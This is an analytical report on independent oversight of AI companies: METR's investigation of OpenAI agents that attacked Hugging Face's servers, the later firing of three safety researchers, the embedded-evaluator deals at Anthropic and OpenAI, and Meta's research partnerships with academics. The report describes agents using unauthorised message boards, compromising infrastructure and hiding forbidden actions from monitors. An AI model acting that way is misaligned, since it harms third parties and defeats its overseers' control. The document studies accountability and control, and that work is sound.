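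In this case, questions from outsiders led OpenAI to show more than it had first offered. The investigators had planned a single visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. After they wrote up what they had found and what was missing, OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 August and again on 15–16 August, making six days in all. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates from the first set, that covered the great majority of the agents that had used the main message board.

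The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The investigators could request data but could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves. They also could not run the experimental model behind about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the attack. OpenAI said it had also closed the model to its own researchers.

METR followed its usual policy of taking no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. These AI readers missed data, reported differences between datasets that did not exist, and sometimes uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents they were describing. The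 investigators checked samples where they could and acknowledged that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

Mother Jones cited these weaknesses as evidence that the study was incomplete. The investigators would agree, but they could not have covered so much material in six days without AI help. The weaknesses affect the account of the agents' motives more than the message count. The account rests partly on an AI classification of 100 transcripts that nobody had time to inspect carefully, whereas the count comes directly from a large dump of the message board.

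### What OpenAI could keep out of the report

The two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh, which asked whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The investigation's scope excluded larger questions about whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were any good. OpenAI also chose the period to be investigated, which ended on 13 July. OpenAI itself reported that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after 13 July, but the investigators could not look into either.

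A regulator deciding whether OpenAI could safely run such tests again would need answers to most of the excluded questions. But there was a practical reason to leave them out. The Decoder reported that METR had said a full investigation, including the root causes in training, could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over a hundred in the private version, and cut some context about how the main model had been trained and used. The investigators' one safeguard against misleading cuts was that they could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text did not mention. They stated that it had not. Readers therefore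 know that the report was redacted and what the investigators thought of the redactions, which is more than they can learn from most system cards.

OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response. In a footnote, they say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions and deserve credit for disclosing this, but investigators with a legal right of entry would not have had to worry about future invitations.

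### What the investigation achieved without legal force

No law at the time required OpenAI to show these transcripts to outsiders. Hugging Face could describe what had happened on its own servers, but OpenAI held the agents' messages and reasoning. OpenAI also published its own report, but without the investigation, readers would have had only the company's word for what those records contained. The investigators called the exercise an excellent precedent, and on openness they have a good case.

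The investigators had no comparable influence over what OpenAI did next. The agreement did not require the company to respond to their findings. They had no mandate to verify OpenAI's own report and did not see it before publication. OpenAI tightened its safety requirements after the attack, but it decided for itself what to change. It could also have refused the investigation, or ended it after two days and 285 transcripts. The investigators could then have complained publicly about the gaps, but they had no power to demand the remaining material.

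It is hard to tell whether the report raised or lowered the pressure for binding rules. The attack had caused alarm before the report appeared. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), over a thousand employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter in July calling for slower development. Many safety researchers wanted evaluators to have wider access to investigate such incidents thoroughly. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to expand that access. His promise met part of the demand with another voluntary measure, although the report gave supporters of legislation a detailed example to cite.

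### The dismissal of three safety researchers

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the METR investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the company's response to the attack.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, the company said an internal investigation had confirmed breaches of its procedures, and it described a pattern of misconduct. It later added that the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a further statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant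 breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned in their public letter. OpenAI denied that it had ever dismissed anyone for raising safety concerns. It did not specify the information or the breach, saying it generally keeps employment matters private.

The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote, in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that a manager told him he was being fired for how he had communicated with METR. He received no details and nothing in writing, and he pointed out that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property,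 which he denies, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, as the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted.

Wang's case concerned an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. According to the letter, as summarised in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, she opened a sensitive message by accident and told an executive. The letter also says the three coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives.

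METR declined to comment, and the public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, and it would be less willing to let evaluators in if its staff could share whatever they liked. If the three broke clear rules, the dismissals may have been justified. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged breaches, imposed the penalty and kept the evidence private. No outside body has reviewed its decision.

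The dismissals could also make evaluators' work harder. The METR team had relied on OpenAI staff to explain how the company assembled its datasets, and employees who are unsure what they may share will probably share less. According to CNBC, Balesni said publicly that former colleagues were confused and afraid to speak, though he is not a neutral witness. The letter asked OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, sympathised with the three but accepted that the company might have good legal or ethical reasons for its silence. He called clear rules on outside contact a key early test of OpenAI's intentions.

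OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included keeping its promise to embed outside assessors. It announced the first of these arrangements in November. Mother Jones reported that under OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, the company chooses which employees the assessors may speak to.

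## Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

The team that investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days inside OpenAI. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much longer access. Amodei's essay of 12 September called for evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Altman matched the pledge the same day. He said evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to an NPR report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. Days later OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence".

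Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explained what embedded evaluators can do that ordinary testers cannot. With an employee's access, they can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and speak directly to staff. They can also check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, which is hard to learn from testing a finished model. Anthropic acknowledged in the same announcement that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

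### Negotiating over publication

The talks after the pledges were difficult. A Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express cited two people who said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to a rival. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear is plausible, since METR now has agreements with both companies. But to judge how dangerous a model is, an evaluator may need the facts a company most wants to protect, such as how it trained the model.

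Anthropic said this account did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the talks had progressed by 8 October. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major redactions.

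OpenAI had recently departed from that practice. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an exercise from 21 July to 11 August, in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The two evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, gave OpenAI the right to redact it, and could not independently disclose the redactions. They said they expected more openness next time.

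METR published its own wishes on 14 October. It wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, CNA reported. Anthropic announced its new arrangement the next day.

### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff may otherwise share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company encourages its staff to do so.

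METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then publicly describe the redactions, without revealing the removed information, and say whether it considers them justified. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly. METR did not have this right in the summer pilot at OpenAI.

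Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies and relies on donations from individuals and philanthropic organisations, and on public institutions such as the UK AI Security Institute.

METR is the only evaluator on the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators on the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. SecureBio is on the lowest tier, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. It has already published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous Risk Report and is now examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report.

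Anthropic's stated reason for the permission rule is that SecureBio is a new evaluator, not that findings about biological weapons are dangerous to publish. It told The Indian Express that it reserves the right to comment on and approve all new evaluators' reports while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the current review. This is a reasonable way to build trust, but an evaluator that hopes for more access has a reason to avoid a dispute over its first report, because Anthropic alone decides whether to grant it.

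Anthropic has a different relationship with Accenture, a large consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Anthropic will pay Accenture, which is awkward because Anthropic listed independence among the things an evaluator needs in its October announcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

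### METR's November report on Anthropic

In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) wrote that Anthropic would not be able to silence its new evaluators. A report that METR published on 5 November provides an early test of this claim. METR examined how much faster Anthropic is now improving its models, which matters because AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors.

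METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

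The estimate draws on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

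The report also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private disclosures. In August, Anthropic acknowledged in its public Risk Report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, which METR had read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

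Anthropic's public sentence matched its best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to two. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one meets one of the two conditions for a mandatory outside review. METR's figure does not prove that any model has met this condition, partly because METR attributes some of the acceleration to other causes. But people who read only the public report could not have known how open the question was.

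METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public has METR's conclusion but only some of the best evidence. This raises doubt about how narrow the "narrow categories" are. UA.News lists them as customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture, but most of the best evidence about the speed of research seems unlikely to fall into those three. Anthropic said in October that information about computing power and training is commercially sensitive, so the real list may be longer. Most of METR's work for its report also took place before the October announcement, perhaps on different terms.

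### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI developed its plans more slowly. On 22 September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle was time for the company to fix findings before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, each with its own task and terms.

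Apollo Research has the longest assignment of known length. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the methods people use to align or control them, or would use to control their successors. The work covers four claims from OpenAI's post, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess.

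Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the four agreements. Transluce's staff will have access to a handful of models for six weeks from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw chains of thought, selected evaluations and many transcripts. OpenAI must approve each staff member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It does not pay Transluce, but it covers the cost of computing. The two organisations intend to carry out a longer assessment in early 2027, which would also examine how test results influence decisions to release a model.

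METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend, in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR can sample copies of the model saved at different points in the run, and records of the model's behaviour and of warnings from OpenAI's monitors. It sets its own priorities within that run. There is only preliminary agreement on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring.

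This is less than METR had wanted. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in October METR proposed a method for alignment assessments that would establish the worst plausible outcomes of a developer's AI agents. The proposal was for a broad survey of misalignment, and thezvi notes that METR had asked to analyse internal incidents, giving Hugging Face as an example. Mother Jones reported that METR would ideally see as much of a company's code and infrastructure, including training and simulation code, as an employee researching the same topic. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive" than this proposal. A survey limited to one training run cannot show whether any serious problems it finds also occur in the company's other models.

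The fourth organisation, Goodfire, specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its researchers will monitor training runs, trace unwanted behaviour and help correct it. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for the findings, though Goodfire will publish some of them. The arrangement looked much like contract work to thezvi. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire is poorly placed to judge models it helps to fix.

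Apollo may speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and can ask to speak to others. If any other employee approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, Boise State Public Radio reported. Apollo cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

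OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce has editorial control of its report, subject to redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. It also agreed not to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Both evaluators can tell the public if restrictions on their reports affected their conclusions. Transluce will also list what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined.

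### The two programmes compared

The five questions about control show where the programmes differ. The OpenAI column combines four agreements, and the details come mostly from Apollo and Transluce, whose terms are the best known.

| Question | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope? | Anthropic chooses the evaluator. METR covers risks, incidents and company practices, using its own methods. | OpenAI chooses the assessors and agrees a specific task with each. METR sets priorities within one training run. |
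| Who controls access? | Anthropic, which gives METR about as much as its own risk teams, with three exclusions. | OpenAI, which selects models, records and staff, and decides on requests for more. |
| Who decides on publication? | METR, after redactions in predefined categories that it can publicly dispute. | Apollo and Transluce, after redactions whose effects they can explain. Transluce cannot report on internal-only models. |
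| What must follow a bad finding? | No duty to fix the fault, delay a model or reply. | No such duty either. A board committee receives Transluce's unredacted findings. |
| Who can change or end it? | Anthropic can end access that no law requires it to give. | The Apollo and Transluce pilots last four months and six weeks. Any further work needs OpenAI's consent. |

Anthropic's arrangement is better for outsiders on access and publication. On the last two questions, the programmes are much alike.

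### Following a disputed finding to publication

Suppose evaluators conclude that a new model sometimes hides forbidden actions from the company's monitors. The company replies that the evaluators provoked this behaviour with an artificial test, and that the model would never act this way in ordinary use. Such disputes are likely, because it is often unclear whether a model's behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour elsewhere.

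At Anthropic, the METR team can search internal systems for similar cases outside the test and question the engineers who trained the model, without first getting each name approved. Anthropic can dispute the team's conclusion but cannot block it. However, Anthropic can have even the most convincing evidence removed if it falls into a protected category. METR then publishes its conclusion without that evidence and says whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic can publish its own objections, and readers have to judge the disagreement without seeing the evidence.

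At OpenAI, the outcome depends on who finds the fault. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that colleagues have seen the model do the same thing in their daily work, which would help greatly to settle the dispute. If the engineer is not on the approved list, OpenAI joins the discussion before Apollo hears the details. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo still needs an attestation from OpenAI or independent proof before it can publish the remark. The rule has a sensible purpose, since employees can misremember or repeat rumours, and a formal statement is firmer evidence. But it lets OpenAI decide whether to confirm Apollo's best evidence in a dispute between them. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to attest, which would at least alert readers.

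If Transluce found the same fault in a model that OpenAI uses only internally, it could not publish the result at all. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on an experimental model that OpenAI had not released, so this restriction covers a kind of model that has already caused trouble. Transluce can take disagreements about access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also gets the full findings. OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions about a model, so people with real power would learn of the fault. But they are part of OpenAI's own governance, and nothing compels them to act or to explain themselves in public.

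Once the report is published, the terms announced by the companies and evaluators require nothing further of either company. Neither has to correct the fault, pause training, postpone a release, respond to the report or let the evaluators return to check a repair. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide what to do about the model, as they would have without METR. A law or a court could still impose duties on either company.

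Companies often respond to evaluators anyway. After the summer pilot, OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its safeguards in actual use, although METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI automating AI research, and said it expected the company to revise the public version in ways METR's updated review anticipated. METR promised a further review if other changes affected its opinion. A company that wants to keep its evaluators' good opinion has reason to listen to them. That incentive is weakest when following their advice would hurt the company, for instance by delaying an important model while a competitor releases its own.

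### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Much of the criticism after 16 November compared OpenAI's terms with what Altman had said. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI has the final say over much of the investigation and gives each assessor different terms. It also found the word "collaborations" telling. The lawsuit is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the magazine's tone, but the magazine's main factual points match what the assessors published. Transluce wrote that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's.

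Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She said employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Slack would let assessors see what staff tell one another when no evaluator is present, and without it they depend much more on knowing what to ask for.

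thezvi raised an objection about purpose. None of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. Anthropic had listed the same task in September. OpenAI's assessors could all do excellent work on their assigned topics without noticing that the company had broken a promise in its Preparedness Framework. He was nonetheless glad that the assessments were happening, and thought OpenAI had picked credible partners.

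The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October also think the company is retreating. Mikita Balesni recalled that outside assessors were negotiating over small improvements in access during his last week there. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations, given Altman's public commitment, and says nobody had a good answer. Tomek Korbak called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. Both have a personal dispute with OpenAI, but they saw some of the talks from the inside.

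OpenAI replied through Boise State Public Radio that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. OpenAI is right about the standards, and Anthropic had made the same point. The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start with short pilots and why the four agreements differ, but not the gap between the pilots and Altman's promise, because Anthropic faced the same problem in October and still gave METR wider access. However, only one evaluator at Anthropic has that access, and SecureBio needs permission to publish, while Apollo and Transluce do not.

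The follow-up work planned for 2027 will be the fairest test of OpenAI's intentions. If Transluce gets the broader access the two sides have discussed, the November terms will look like a cautious beginning. The details are not final, and Transluce cannot force OpenAI to agree to them.

### How far evaluators resemble bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to detect risks before they affect the public. Like those examiners, METR's staff work on site and see records that the company would not show to outsiders. Because both groups are there continuously, they should find problems that an occasional visitor would miss.

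The comparison is weaker when it comes to authority. In the United States, federal law entitles bank examiners to inspect a bank's books, and the bank cannot choose its examiners or dismiss them after a bad report. The examiners' agencies can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it and remove its managers. METR has only the access that Anthropic grants, and no agency with such powers backs it, so it remains closer to Bovens's ombudsman than to a bank examiner.

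The small number of evaluators is another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, said the comparison with bank examiners "works against" Anthropic. He argued that large banks have teams of examiners with rotating staff and decades of practice, while six people at an AI company would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. Rotation matters because examiners who stay too long with one bank can come to see things as its managers do, and METR's staff already have many personal and professional ties to the companies. Krell still welcomed the arrangement as a real step, and John Strand, who owns another security firm, called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for.

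METR is more open than bank examiners. It publishes its findings and can complain about redactions, while examiners' reports on individual banks are normally confidential. Examiners can work in private because their agencies have the power to act on what they find. An evaluator without that power has to rely on publicity, so each redaction does more harm to its work than it would to an examiner's.

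The comparison also suggests a solution to the funding problem. National banks in the United States pay for their federal supervision through compulsory fees, so a bank cannot punish its regulator by withholding payment. Pooled or government funding, which Anthropic prefers, would move AI evaluation in that direction. According to Tom's Hardware, some critics see the same conflicts of interest in private AI auditing as in accounting, and think only state regulation can solve them.

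### Embedded evaluators and the demand for regulation

CNA reported that both companies and the Trump administration have presented independent evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down. This could weaken demand for binding rules, particularly if officials come to treat an evaluator's presence as sufficient. OpenAI says that its assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement of September. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* took this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act, while thezvi wrote that nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything. OpenAI's statement is weak evidence for either reading. Political pressure could have led to the programme, which could now reduce that pressure.

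The evidence so far does not show that voluntary transparency has replaced external accountability. METR could not have written its November report on Anthropic without access to the company's private figures. According to Boise State Public Radio, the report alarmed people who fear that AI systems will soon build their successors without human help, and some of them are calling for new regulation of that practice. Transluce said in its own announcement that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight". California sued OpenAI at about the time the company announced its assessors. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cited the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI negotiated the terms on which its assessors may question it, but it cannot set those terms for a court.

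## Meta's research access for academics

Meta was negotiating with academics over records and redactions several years before AI companies began negotiating with evaluators over much the same things. Meta, called Facebook until 2021, owns Facebook and Instagram. Only it can see exactly what appeared in each user's feed, or give thousands of people a different feed and observe the effect. Academics who study social media and elections have therefore depended on Meta for access, first through voluntary partnerships and more recently through a legal right in the European Union.

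### Social Science One

In March 2018 journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz built by an academic. The scandal increased demand for outside scrutiny of Facebook, but also gave the company good reason to be careful about sharing data with academics. A month later Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford announced a partnership with Facebook that became Social Science One. Facebook would supply data, charitable foundations would pay for the research, and academics would choose the projects. Facebook would have no right to approve the findings.

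These terms gave researchers generous freedom to publish, but for a long time they had few results to report. Facebook spent nearly two years working out how to share its main dataset, on the links people posted, without exposing individual users. In 2019 the foundations threatened to withdraw. Facebook added random errors to the version it released in February 2020, which protected privacy but made small effects hard to detect.

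The data also contained an accidental error. In 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the figures did not match a report Facebook had published. The company then admitted that it had left out about half of its American users. Researchers had been free to publish what they liked but could not check the data, and they had to reconsider work they had already done.

### How the 2020 election study worked

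In August 2020, Facebook announced a more ambitious partnership to study how its platforms affected people's politics during the US presidential campaign. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who had both worked on Social Science One, led the outside team. The team had 17 members, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*.

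Meta's staff handled the raw data, and the academics relied on them to extract it and run analyses. Several rules were meant to stop Meta from using this position to influence the results. Meta covered the research costs, but the academics took no pay from the company. Tucker told Bloomberg's Kurt Wagner (2020) that this was "crucial to our independence". The team also pre-registered the studies, filing its hypotheses and planned analyses before seeing the results, so neither side could quietly change the question to get a more convenient answer.

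Academics were the lead authors and had the final say over the text. Meta could check drafts for privacy and legal problems, but it had agreed not to block papers because of their findings. Michael Wagner, a professor of mass communications at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, independently observed the whole process and was free to comment on it publicly, according to Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023).

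### The chronological feed experiment

The first four papers appeared in July 2023, almost three years after the election. Critics had long blamed political polarization on the algorithms that choose and order the posts in each user's feed. One of the papers, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), tested what happens without those algorithms.

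About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. For three months from late September 2020, a randomly chosen group on each platform got a feed that showed the newest posts first, while the others kept the default algorithm. The researchers compared what the groups saw, how they used the platforms and how they answered surveys about politics.

People with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content, more content from untrustworthy sources and, on Facebook, less uncivil language. But their political attitudes did not measurably change. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), the announcement from Tucker's research centre, CSMaP, reported that the other changes to the feed had no measurable effect on attitudes either.

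These results provide little evidence about the long-term effects of social media. Malhotra pointed out in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization* that political attitudes change very slowly, and that people who find their feed dull may turn to cable television or other websites instead. The experiment also changed the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone around them kept theirs, so it could not show how politics would differ if nobody had an algorithmic feed.

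Even so, no outsider could have run this experiment without Meta, and the partnership kept producing results. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) removed political ads from users' feeds for six weeks before the election. They found no detectable effect on turnout, polarization or how people rated the candidates.

### Why the observer advised against the model

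Michael Wagner published his assessment, "Independence by Permission", in *Science* alongside the first papers. He judged the studies rigorous, transparent and ethical. According to UW–Madison's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape political views*, he found flaws in the process but concluded that Meta had mostly kept its promises and given the academics most of the independence they sought. The rules on money, pre-registration and authorship therefore seem to have worked.

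Yet Wagner also wrote that the project was "not a model for future industry academy collaborations", in a passage read out in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. His first main reason was that Meta's staff understood the company's data and code far better than the academics did. Outsiders cannot ask for data they do not know exists, and Meta had little incentive to tell them about it. His second was that Meta influenced the order of work, and therefore which studies were finished first. The researchers could write each paper honestly while Meta still had a large say in which questions were answered.

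Some participants agreed with Wagner. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reported that academics on the project valued the data but did not want future partnerships to depend on a company's permission. The political scientist Kevin Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, agreed with both halves of Wagner's verdict and joked that readers could tell the academics were independent because Meta's press release used the word 18 times.

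### An algorithm that changed during the experiment

A year later, another group of academics found a problem with the feed experiment. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election, while the experiment was still running, to limit false claims of voter fraud. Courthouse News reported that there were 63 of these "break glass" changes and that the critics estimated they cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%.

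People in the comparison group saw less misinformation after Facebook changed the default algorithm, which ranked their feeds. The chronological feed shows the newest posts first, so it had no such ranking to adjust. The default algorithm therefore looked better against the chronological feed than it would have in an ordinary month, and readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's usual algorithm protects people from misinformation.

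*Science* published the criticism with a response from Guess and colleagues (UMass Amherst, 2024). Malhotra has also said that the research applies only to the algorithms as they were in the autumn of 2020. That limit is fair, but a reader who saw only "default algorithms" in the abstract would not know how unusual those weeks were. The criticism is less damaging to the finding on attitudes. People with the chronological feed saw more untrustworthy content and still did not answer the political questions differently, although nobody can say how they would have compared with users of Facebook's normal feed.

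The critics worried that a company could deliberately rig such an experiment in future, but they did not accuse Facebook of trying to. Facebook had an obvious reason to act after the election, it had spoken publicly about some of the measures, and the critics applauded them. According to University College Dublin's summary, a platform can learn from pre-registration well in advance what researchers will measure, but it does not have to announce changes to its algorithm. Pre-registration, which protects a study from biased researchers, could therefore help a company that wanted to look good. Bagchi and colleagues supported their account of the emergency changes by citing a select committee of the US House of Representatives, which had the power to subpoena documents.

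### How Meta used the results

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the 2023 papers as further evidence that key features of the company's platforms do not, on their own, cause harmful polarization. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* reported that some of the academics behind the studies disagreed with this interpretation. The campaign group Free Press (2023) accused Meta of seizing on limited research to avoid accountability.

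Meta used the studies to defend itself, but that does not show that they weakened the demand for regulation. They came too late to do so in Europe, where the EU had adopted its Digital Services Act (DSA) in 2022. Experience with voluntary access may even have strengthened the case for a law. According to *Digital Services Act*, a 2026 article on the German news site Netzpolitik, platforms' frequent refusal to share data voluntarily was one reason for the act. In the United States, Persily, the co-founder of Social Science One, drafted a bill in 2021 that would have forced platforms to open their data. Senators took up the idea, but it had not become law when the studies appeared.

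### The end of CrowdTangle and the right to data

While the election study continued, Meta was closing CrowdTangle, a more widely available source of data. The tool let journalists and researchers follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram in near real time. Meta had bought it in 2016 and shut it down in mid-August 2024, less than three months before the next presidential election. Its replacement, the Meta Content Library, required an application and excluded most commercial newsrooms.

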